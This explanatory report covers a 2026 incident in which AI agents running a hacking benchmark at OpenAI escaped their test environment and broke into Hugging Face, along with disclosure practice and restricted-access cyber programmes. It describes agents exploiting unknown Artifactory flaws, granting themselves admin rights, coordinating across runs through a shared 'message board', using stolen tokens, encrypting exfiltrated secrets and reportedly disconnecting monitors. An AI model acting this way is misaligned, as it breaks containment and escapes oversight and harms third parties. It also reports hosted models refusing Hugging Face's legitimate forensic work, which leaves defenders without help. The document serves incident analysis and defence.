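# Coordinated security response between AI developers and open-model platforms: investigation, patching and restricted access

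## The parties, the terms and how software flaws are normally handled

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. The models were trying to get the answers to their test, and they escaped their isolated environment through unknown flaws in a package server made by a third company, JFrog. Hugging Face's security team found the intruder, shut it out and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. The two companies then investigated together, and JFrog repaired its software. OpenAI also added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. The quality of this response matters well beyond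 the three firms, because thousands of companies run JFrog's software, developers download from Hugging Face every day, and OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common as more models acquire the necessary skills.

### Three companies and one test

OpenAI developed the models and ran the test. According to a Hugging Face technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), OpenAI used its own infrastructure, and the researchers who maintain the benchmark were not involved. The models worked as agents, meaning software ran them in a loop with tools so that they could act over many steps. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol as a hosted model, which customers can use only through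 a provider's service and under that provider's rules. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The benchmark was *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 898 real flaws in everyday programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. It measures whether an agent given an input known to trigger a flaw can turn that input into a working attack. Testers switch off the safety classifiers, the filters that block requests or answers flagged as dangerous, because otherwise the score would mostly measure the filters.

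The benchmark's results support this. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 built no working attacks. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got past looking around. With the filters off, it built working attacks on 120 of the 898 flaws within two hours each, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so for 157. Academics led by Berkeley designed the benchmark, while co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and access to models. They argue that defenders need these measurements too, since a flaw that a machine can turn into an attack in two hours should be among the first repaired. But turning off the filters removes one layer of protection during the test. OpenAI had also reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, so safety depended almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment.

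Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, is a platform where people upload and download AI models and datasets. It is best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Daily Security Review reports in *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* that the platform hosts hundreds of thousands of models, datasets and demonstration apps, and that its users range from lone researchers to Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI is also a customer, and its first message to Hugging Face about the break-in, on 17 July, was a worried question about whether its own data was safe.

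JFrog makes Artifactory, the package server, which keeps copies of ready-made software components so that machines inside a company can install them without contacting the public internet. OpenAI had put one in its research environment partly for safety, to reduce direct outside connections. The flaws were in Artifactory, but nobody broke into JFrog itself. OpenAI was running its own copy, separate from the cloud service that JFrog operates. The flaws are a public matter because JFrog has so many customers. In April 2025 it claimed more than 7,000, including a majority of the Fortune 100.

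### From private report to public notice

The software industry has a settled way of dealing with a newly found flaw, which it calls coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells whoever can fix the flaw in private, and the details come out once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The standard handbook is CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*; CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and software makers. A typical case runs like this:

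1. **Private report.** The finder writes to the maker's security address, describing the flaw, the versions it affects and what an attacker could do with it. A finder who wants help can go to CERT/CC, which, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lays out, checks the report and then contacts the maker itself. It turns down some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the staff.
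2. **Reproduction.** The maker's engineers try to trigger the flaw themselves. Good reports include a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real.
3. **Fix.** The engineers write a patch, which corrects the flawed code. If that takes time they may first offer a mitigation, which blocks use of the flaw and leaves the code as it was.
4. **CVE number.** The flaw gets an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Some companies have authority to number flaws in their own products, and JFrog is one.
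5. **Release.** The maker ships the corrected version.
6. **Publication.** The maker or the finder publishes an advisory naming the affected versions, and the CVE record goes into public databases.

At the fourth step, companies often don't assign CVE numbers to flaws on their own servers, because a number is mainly useful to people who have something to install. OpenAI, for example, generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to server-side problems. The public catalogue is therefore a much better record of flaws in products like Artifactory than of flaws inside websites.

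The six steps put no time pressure on the maker, so finders and coordinators set deadlines. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, though it will negotiate and will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. An independent researcher who follows the template letter in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a how-to guide, promises to publish after 90 days. The security company VulnCheck allows 120 days under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, with no extensions, and cuts this to 7 if it finds that someone is exploiting the flaw. All three set their own deadlines, but each tells the maker in advance roughly when the flaw will be made public.

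How long users stay at risk once a fix is ready depends heavily on who runs the software. The maker of a cloud product runs the servers, so it can install the patch for everyone before it announces anything. With a self-hosted product, each customer runs its own copy and has to see the notice, test the new version, schedule downtime and install the update. JFrog sells Artifactory both ways, and in its advisories it tells self-hosted customers to upgrade and cloud customers that no action is required. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog conceded that self-hosted systems take more effort to monitor and update.

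Publishing an advisory alerts customers who have not yet upgraded, but it also helps attackers find the flaw. Even a patch released without comment can help them, since anyone can compare the new version with the old one. VulnCheck therefore treats any published patch as a public disclosure.

### How OpenAI reports flaws, and how Hugging Face receives them

OpenAI had rules for reporting flaws in other people's software a year before it needed them in this case. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), OpenAI reported that its systems had already found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in other people's software, and that it expected many more. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds by reviewing code, by hand or with AI, and flaws that turn up while it is using someone else's product. The second category fairly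 describes what happened with Artifactory in July 2026.

Under the policy, OpenAI first validates a finding. A security engineer then reviews the report before it goes out, even if an automated system found the flaw. If an engineer found it, a second engineer reviews the report. OpenAI sends the report privately, normally through the maker's preferred channel, and avoids public bug trackers. It also checks whether it uses the affected product itself.

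Unusually, OpenAI doesn't commit to a date for publishing a flaw. It normally waits for the maker's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it when there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw, when the maker can't be reached or isn't acting with proper diligence, when the law requires it, or when disclosure is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. OpenAI argues that AI will find more bugs and harder ones, and that makers will need longer to fix them well.

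That policy is considerate to software maintainers but less good for users, who can't tell how long a known flaw will stay secret, and a slow maker faces no deadline. JFrog, which was on the receiving end, argued for speed more bluntly than OpenAI did, saying that a maker that sits on a machine-found zero-day for weeks is handing attackers a gift. The policy is also not a contract, so OpenAI may depart from it at any time.

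Hugging Face has a simpler process and takes reports by email at security@huggingface.co. Its notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), gave that address to users who feared that the break-in had affected them and to anyone with a security concern to report.

### Files from strangers

Those reports can concern two different kinds of problem, which the press tends to confuse. In a malicious upload, someone puts a harmful file on the platform, and the harm occurs on the computers of people who download and run it. In an intrusion, the attacker gets into the platform's own servers.

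A clear case of the first came two months before the break-in. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), from the AI security firm HiddenLayer, describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The fake repeated OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

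HiddenLayer thought those numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of people who ran the script is unknown. HiddenLayer reported the page, and Hugging Face confirmed that it broke the platform's terms and took it down. The researchers also found six more malicious uploads with nearly identical code, which another account had posted in April.

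The disclosure procedure does not apply to a case like this, because no software was broken. Hugging Face's systems served the upload to anyone who requested it, as they are meant to. The remedies are removal, a warning to users, and perhaps stricter vetting. Daily Security Review contrasted AI platforms with phone app stores, which have long invested in reviewing what they carry. It suggested that platforms verify accounts that publish under the names of well-known AI companies. Verification would take away some of the ease of sharing that made Hugging Face popular.

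The July case was an intrusion, although it too began with an upload. Hugging Face's servers open and process the datasets they store, for example to show visitors the first few rows. AI datasets often include loading scripts or configuration files that contain instructions, and if the processing software follows them, it runs a stranger's code on the platform's machines. Hugging Face traced the break-in to two places where its software could run such code, and called its data-processing pipeline the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

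This problem is not quite unique to AI platforms, since any service that opens its users' files has a version of it. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, SANS Internet Storm Center concluded from the case that whatever executes code should be isolated, a lesson older than AI. But the problem is more serious for AI platforms because accepting files from strangers is central to their business, and many of those files contain code.

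An intruder on the servers can do things that a malicious upload cannot, such as read private data or alter other people's published files that users already trust. Cleanup is therefore harder. It requires containment (cutting off the intruder's access) and credential rotation (cancelling every password, key or token that may have leaked and issuing new ones). Hugging Face did both and rebuilt the affected machines. As of 16 July, it knew that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

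### Where the procedure stops fitting

Coordinated disclosure assumes that whoever finds a flaw will go no further than demonstrating it and will report it privately. In July, the models found flaws in Artifactory and used them immediately, before any person knew the flaws existed. CERT/CC's 45-day period would not have helped, because it starts when a flaw is reported, and no one could have reported these yet.

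Models also find flaws that nobody asked them to find. Each ExploitGym task names one flaw to attack, and the agent proves success by retrieving a secret value it shouldn't be able to reach. GPT-5.5 retrieved the value 210 times, but in 90 of those runs it got in by another route. When Wang and colleagues read through such runs, they found that the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby, and had occasionally given up on the assigned flaw and looked for a new one. Some of these were probably old bugs that the model already knew about, since the software versions were out of date. Still, a test built on known flaws can reveal unknown ones, which someone then has to check and report. OpenAI's policy requires an engineer to look at every report, so the supply of engineers limits how fast the warnings go out. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library also has no security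 team like JFrog's to receive them.

Normal disclosure practice also fits poorly when the finder's employer may be the intruder. OpenAI's policy treats active exploitation as a reason to go public early, but in July OpenAI's own agents were doing the exploiting. Deadlines usually shrink during an attack because the attacker is at large and defenders need a warning. OpenAI could shut its agents down, which favours keeping quiet until the patch is ready. On the other hand, the agents had left attack material in publicly accessible storage on an outside service, where someone else could have found it.

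The procedure for handling software flaws had no step for telling Hugging Face what it needed to know after the break-in: what the intruder had taken, which credentials it held and where it had put them. Much of that information was in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI had a reputation and possibly a legal position to protect. By 21 July, OpenAI was both a customer reporting a bug to JFrog and the source of the attack on Hugging Face, which had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

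## February to July 2026: access to cyber-capable models is restricted

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, and added Hugging Face to the programme less than six months later. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cyber capability, the first time it had done so for a launch. The grade comes from its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to grade dangerous abilities and decide what protections a release needs. In April, Anthropic went further and released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had picked.

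### Why developers held models back

A defender and an attacker can send an AI model the same request. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in fixing the code or in attacking it. Refusing such requests hinders legitimate security work, but a model that answers them will sometimes help an attacker. This mattered little while models were poor at hacking. By February, OpenAI's models could work alone for hours or days, so the company used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and warned that they might disrupt legitimate security work. It offered Trusted Access for Cyber as a way for known defenders to get past some of those filters.

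The clearest outside evidence of the new models' abilities came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, practice networks that an attacker must cross machine by machine. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first survey to full control, which the institute thinks would take people about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level.

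A newer version did better within weeks. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute's May results, in which the model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second range focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed to complete "Cooling Tower". The institute had estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster estimate by a wide margin, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

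These ranges are easier than most real targets because they had no active defenders, they lacked much of the usual protective software, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and couldn't say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

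*Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic has an interest in making its model seem formidable, but it also reported that the maintainers had accepted and patched these flaws, which is harder to exaggerate than a benchmark score.

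### How Trusted Access for Cyber worked

In OpenAI's programme, everyone used the same underlying model, but what a person could do with it depended on how much OpenAI knew about them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this in April as a shift away from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explains that individuals applied by verifying their own identity, while companies requested access for a team. According to its help page in June, OpenAI might ask an organisation about its activities, its security skills, the defensive work it planned and the OpenAI workspace it would use. Approval was not automatic, as OpenAI weighed proof of identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader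 cybersecurity ecosystem". By August, the application also included a check of a government-issued identity document.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI illustrated the difference in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), using a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites:

- **GPT-5.5 with default filters.** Asked to write a working demonstration of the flaw, the model refused, or offered something safer, such as a program that checks whether a system runs an affected version.
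- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber.** The model wrote the demonstration, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user asked it to run the attack against a live website, it declined and offered to help check the user's own systems.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber.** This version wrote a program for attacking the live website and tried it out on a local test server, which it broke into.

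OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders. It covers reading code for flaws, analysing malicious software and checking that a patch works. The top level is for people whose job includes attacking systems with the owner's permission, and OpenAI required stronger verification for it. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mostly in refusing fewer requests. The full version, which OpenAI released on 22 June with *Daybreak* (2026), its wider set of security tools and partnerships, was also more capable. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, the benchmark in the July test, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues had measured about 13% for GPT-5.5 with a two-hour limit, so OpenAI evidently ran the benchmark under different conditions.

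OpenAI loosened its filters for admitted companies but still blocked credential theft, hiding from detection, planting malicious software and attacks on other people's systems. An admitted company could use the access only for its own staff and its own security work. It couldn't resell the access or build it into a product, and it had to keep the workspace separate from anything that served customers.

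OpenAI monitored use of its models through classifiers and its view of what users were doing. This was hard to reconcile with zero data retention, an arrangement under which a developer keeps no copy of a customer's requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its most permissive models for customers with zero data retention and for those using another company's platform, where it could see less about who was using the models and why. This would be a drawback for a security team that wants zero data retention because its requests may contain details of its own weaknesses.

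As part of the programme, OpenAI committed $10 million in usage credits in February to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In June it added Patch the Planet, a scheme founded with the security firm Trail of Bits that pays researchers to check machine-found flaws and prepare fixes before volunteers have to deal with them. More than 30 open-source projects signed up, including the programming languages Python and Go, and OpenAI gave them credits and conditional access to its code-scanning tool.

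### Anthropic's smaller circle

In April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, and set up Project Glasswing to limit who could use the model and for what. Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Partners were to scan their own systems and open-source code, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

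Google and Microsoft were among the eleven. They also acted as distributors, since participants could reach Mythos Preview through either company's cloud service.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people in each case.

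For everyone else, Anthropic had a programme more like OpenAI's. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, a less dangerous model, it tried to reduce the model's hacking skills during training and added filters that block high-risk security requests. ITPro reported that Anthropic invited professionals who ran into those filters to join a new Cyber Verification Program. Membership is free, but members must let Anthropic retain their data. Cycode, a security company that joined, explains that verification can unlock blocked work with a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a flaw to prove that it is real, while ransomware and mass data theft stay blocked for everyone.

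The table compares the two main programmes as they stood before 21 July.

| | Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Admission test** | Identity check and review of purpose, with stronger checks for GPT-5.5-Cyber | Anthropic selects organisations whose software many people depend on and sets security requirements |
| **Tiers** | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals; GPT-5.5-Cyber | Mythos Preview for all partners |
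| **Participants** | From April, expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams; later also several governments | About 50 organisations in April, about 150 more announced in June |
| **Price or credits** | $10 million in credits for selected teams | Up to $100 million in credits, then $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens |
| **Open-source maintainers** | Codex for Open Source and Patch the Planet | Claude for Open Source, plus $4 million in donations to open-source organisations |

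### The case for a head start

Both companies give much the same reason for restricting access. A model that can find software flaws can help either attackers or defenders. If defenders get it first, they can find flaws, report them and install patches, leaving less to exploit when attackers get an equally good model. Each month of exclusive access should therefore reduce the number of old flaws. Anthropic hopes the defenders' advantage could become permanent, because developers can also use such models to catch mistakes before releasing new software.

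Anthropic and OpenAI differ over how many defenders need access. Anthropic first concentrated on organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, which makes sense if the model is dangerous and there is little time. OpenAI wanted to give access to as many legitimate defenders as it could verify. It rejected the idea that a developer should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and argued for objective criteria that it could increasingly apply automatically.

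OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about how far to trust the filters. In April, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for broad release of its current models, and expected versions of them to suffice for the more powerful models it was about to launch. In June, Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It called building them a major challenge. Yet according to 9to5Mac (2026), Anthropic was telling customers that they would have models of that class within weeks. The two statements are compatible only if Anthropic expected to have strong enough safeguards soon.

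### Large firms first

A small security team could reasonably object that these programmes help companies that already have the most help. Glasswing's launch list included some of the richest firms in the world. In June, OpenAI opened a partner programme that let security vendors such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals inside the products they sell, which ordinary members were not allowed to do. The vendors' customers benefit from the model without getting direct access to it.

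Individuals could join OpenAI's programme without an employer's backing, but they had to pass an identity check. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a rejected applicant received a support reply saying that staff could neither override nor explain the result, and that the system allowed no retries or appeals. Another user wrote in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI had withdrawn their access on 7 July because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. Automated vetting can handle thousands of people cheaply, but these complaints show that someone it wrongly rejects may have nobody to turn to. Two complaints are too few to establish how often this happened.

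Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's verification to the checks that banks run on customers. A bank learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Security researchers routinely do abnormal things, so the people who most need access are also likely to be flagged. Helton also wonders whether Anthropic vets users for safety or to protect itself from liability, though it may well be both.

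OpenAI replied that it wants to serve legitimate defenders "large and small" and that clear criteria are the way to do it. This is more convincing for the basic identity check than for the rest of the review. Reviewers must use their judgment to assess an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and they will usually rate a large vendor higher than a lone researcher. OpenAI also pointed to its work with volunteers, including free security scanning that had reached over 1,000 open-source projects by April.

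Anthropic conceded much of the point. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, around a thousand times as many as it had admitted to Glasswing. It said Glasswing was a first stage and that maintainers of critical open-source software would have priority in the next one.

### Stolen and misused accounts

Vetting also makes approved users' accounts worth stealing. An attacker who takes over one gets a model with fewer refusals and the trust given to that user. A dishonest employee with approved access has the same advantages without needing to steal a login.

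From 1 June, OpenAI required individual members who used its most capable and permissive models to log in with a method that resists phishing, meaning that a user can't be tricked into typing the secret into a fake page. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems met the standard. Under the terms for companies that OpenAI had published by August, a customer must report suspected misuse immediately, is responsible for everything done with its credentials, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over a breach of the terms. OpenAI may suspend access whenever it thinks this is necessary.

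These rules protect better against theft than against users who lie about having permission. A classifier can recognise an attack on a live server, but it can't easily tell whether the server's owner agreed to it. At the middle level, OpenAI has the model refuse to carry out such tests. At the top level, the model is supposed to carry them out, so safety depends on who the user is, what OpenAI has approved and whether anyone notices misuse in time. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its later application form, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk meaningfully when combined with its other safeguards. This defence is fair if the remaining filters work, but it is weaker for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has fewer of them.

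These rules apply only to customers. Checking identity documents would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's lead in raw ability was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers about two weeks after Glasswing began. On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that by late June, GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.

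But an attacker needs a model that will comply, and GPT-5.5 with its default filters had built no working attacks for Wang and colleagues. That result supports OpenAI's approach, though it is little evidence of how well the filters withstand people who try to defeat them. The better measure of the head start is therefore the time until someone releases a comparable model without effective safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without such safeguards. OpenAI had predicted in February that broadly available cyber-capable models would soon include open-weight ones, which users can run without a provider's filters.

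Six months covers two consecutive 90-day disclosure periods, so defenders could do a lot in that time if software makers kept up, but in the spring they weren't keeping up. By 22 May, Glasswing's partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) identified checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, counted only 97 fixes for 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers. Both developers responded by moving money and tools towards repair. The head-start argument is strongest for a company like Google, which can patch its own servers as soon as it has a fix, and much weaker for a library that two volunteers maintain and thousands of firms have installed.

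### Hugging Face before the break-in

Hugging Face was probably outside Trusted Access for Cyber until July, although neither company said so outright. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had "brought Hugging Face into" the programme, which suggests that Hugging Face was not already a member. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July complained that hosted models had blocked its investigation, but did not mention membership of the programme.

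Hugging Face's position with Anthropic is less certain. Glasswing's named launch partners do not include Hugging Face or any other company whose main business is hosting other people's models, and neither do the security vendors that OpenAI listed in June. However, Anthropic did not name the 40 or so additional organisations it announced in April or the 150 it announced in June, so a platform could have been among them.

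If no model-hosting platform was given access, that was a gap in the selection. Anthropic was looking for codebases that very many people depend on, and OpenAI's vendor programme was for companies that sell security products and services. A model-hosting platform doesn't fit either description neatly, but an intruder who could alter its files would reach developers across the industry.

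## May to 20 July 2026: two investigations of one intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had reached the internet through a flaw in the Artifactory server that OpenAI's test machines shared. For a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, it couldn't identify the intruder, and OpenAI didn't know that agents on its own machines had attacked anyone, although it had been getting warnings about its agents since May.

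### Missed warnings at OpenAI

The trouble started with tasks that the agents couldn't do. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and then saved a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents could use it without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

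By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI did not name the team or describe any decision that followed. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July.

Hugging Face was the obvious company to warn. On 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face user tokens, which work like passwords, exposed on the public internet. They used these tokens to create a repository on the platform and a small app that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in, and says the agents were doing unrelated research work. But they were using other people's accounts without permission. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face, it could have cancelled the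 tokens and removed the app. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that noticed the internet access also saw the tokens.

OpenAI's agents may have done more in May than the company first described. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times in September, covers the findings of independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller. He found evidence that from 13 May, agents had used two compromised Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had described the agent's activity that day as a search for a missing file with an exposed token. Wiedermann-Moeller and others who reviewed the evidence said the activity looked like an attempt to map or test Hugging Face's network, though they found no sign that it succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified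 Hugging Face of the activity he flagged.

Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching this in May could have prevented the July break-in. That is plausible, since the July break-in also began with specially made files. At the least, Hugging Face would have had two months to examine how its servers handled them. There is also an indirect link through the models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a new, highly persistent research model to 11 June, and this model could read what earlier agents had left on Artifactory.

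Security staff had a much better chance to intervene on 27 June. A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

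This is the hardest decision to defend, because the people on duty knew the most important facts. They may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test were bound to scan networks. But the day before, the agents had used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to make themselves administrators, and they kept their access for another eight days. If the responders had investigated far enough to find that flaw, JFrog could have heard about it up to nine days earlier. The responders had less reason to warn Hugging Face, since the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network.

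Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that let agents run commands on the server. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July, it had a new server running with the shared login removed and the vulnerable routes blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

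At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. That afternoon they set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. They then used a different unknown flaw to get past OpenAI's network controls, so even an instant patch from JFrog for the first flaw wouldn't have stopped them. OpenAI had fixed the security holes it knew about and started running the same kind of agents again. A longer pause would have given it time to read the old messages and ask why agents kept attacking this server. It might then also have found the Hugging Face tokens from May.

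OpenAI staff may have had other warnings. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) cites unnamed people who described notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The reporters could not establish a link to the July break-in. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

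OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It is writing a protocol that specifies how far staff must escalate particular model behaviours, such as trying to get around a boundary or coordinating across separate runs. The protocol will also specify who can stop a run and who arranges to notify outsiders. If OpenAI had followed such rules in June, the on-call staff would have had to escalate the problem, and leaders would at least have known about the message board before they restarted the tests.

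### Hugging Face finds an intruder

On 9 July, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face from there rather than directly from OpenAI's network. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and did most of their work that weekend. Hugging Face later recovered records of 17,613 actions the agents had taken since 9 July, including 7,677 on that Saturday.

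Most of those actions failed. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This probably spared Hugging Face some damage, but it didn't protect the company's secrets, which an intruder can copy without destroying anything.

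Hugging Face used a language model to pick out the serious alerts from its security systems, and a combination of several signals exposed the break-in. Detection took longer than it should have. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's second post, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them at the time.

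The security team cut off network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack to about four and a half days, two and a half of which the agents spent inside its systems. One of its changes after the attack ensures that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

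To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt machines and cancelled the credentials it knew the intruder had taken. It then closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, tightened its rules on what could run on its clusters, began replacing other credentials as a precaution and hired outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI admitted its role, a person familiar with the matter told Satter and colleagues.

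To know which credentials to cancel, the team had to reconstruct what the agents had done. While fighting off the intrusion, it had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the application at Modal. The agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent, so the team found four times as many stolen secrets after working out the encryption as it had with a simple search of the logs. Without this step, Hugging Face might have believed that it had finished while many stolen credentials were still active.

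Hugging Face did this analysis with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after hosted models refused to help. It ran the model on its own machines and estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

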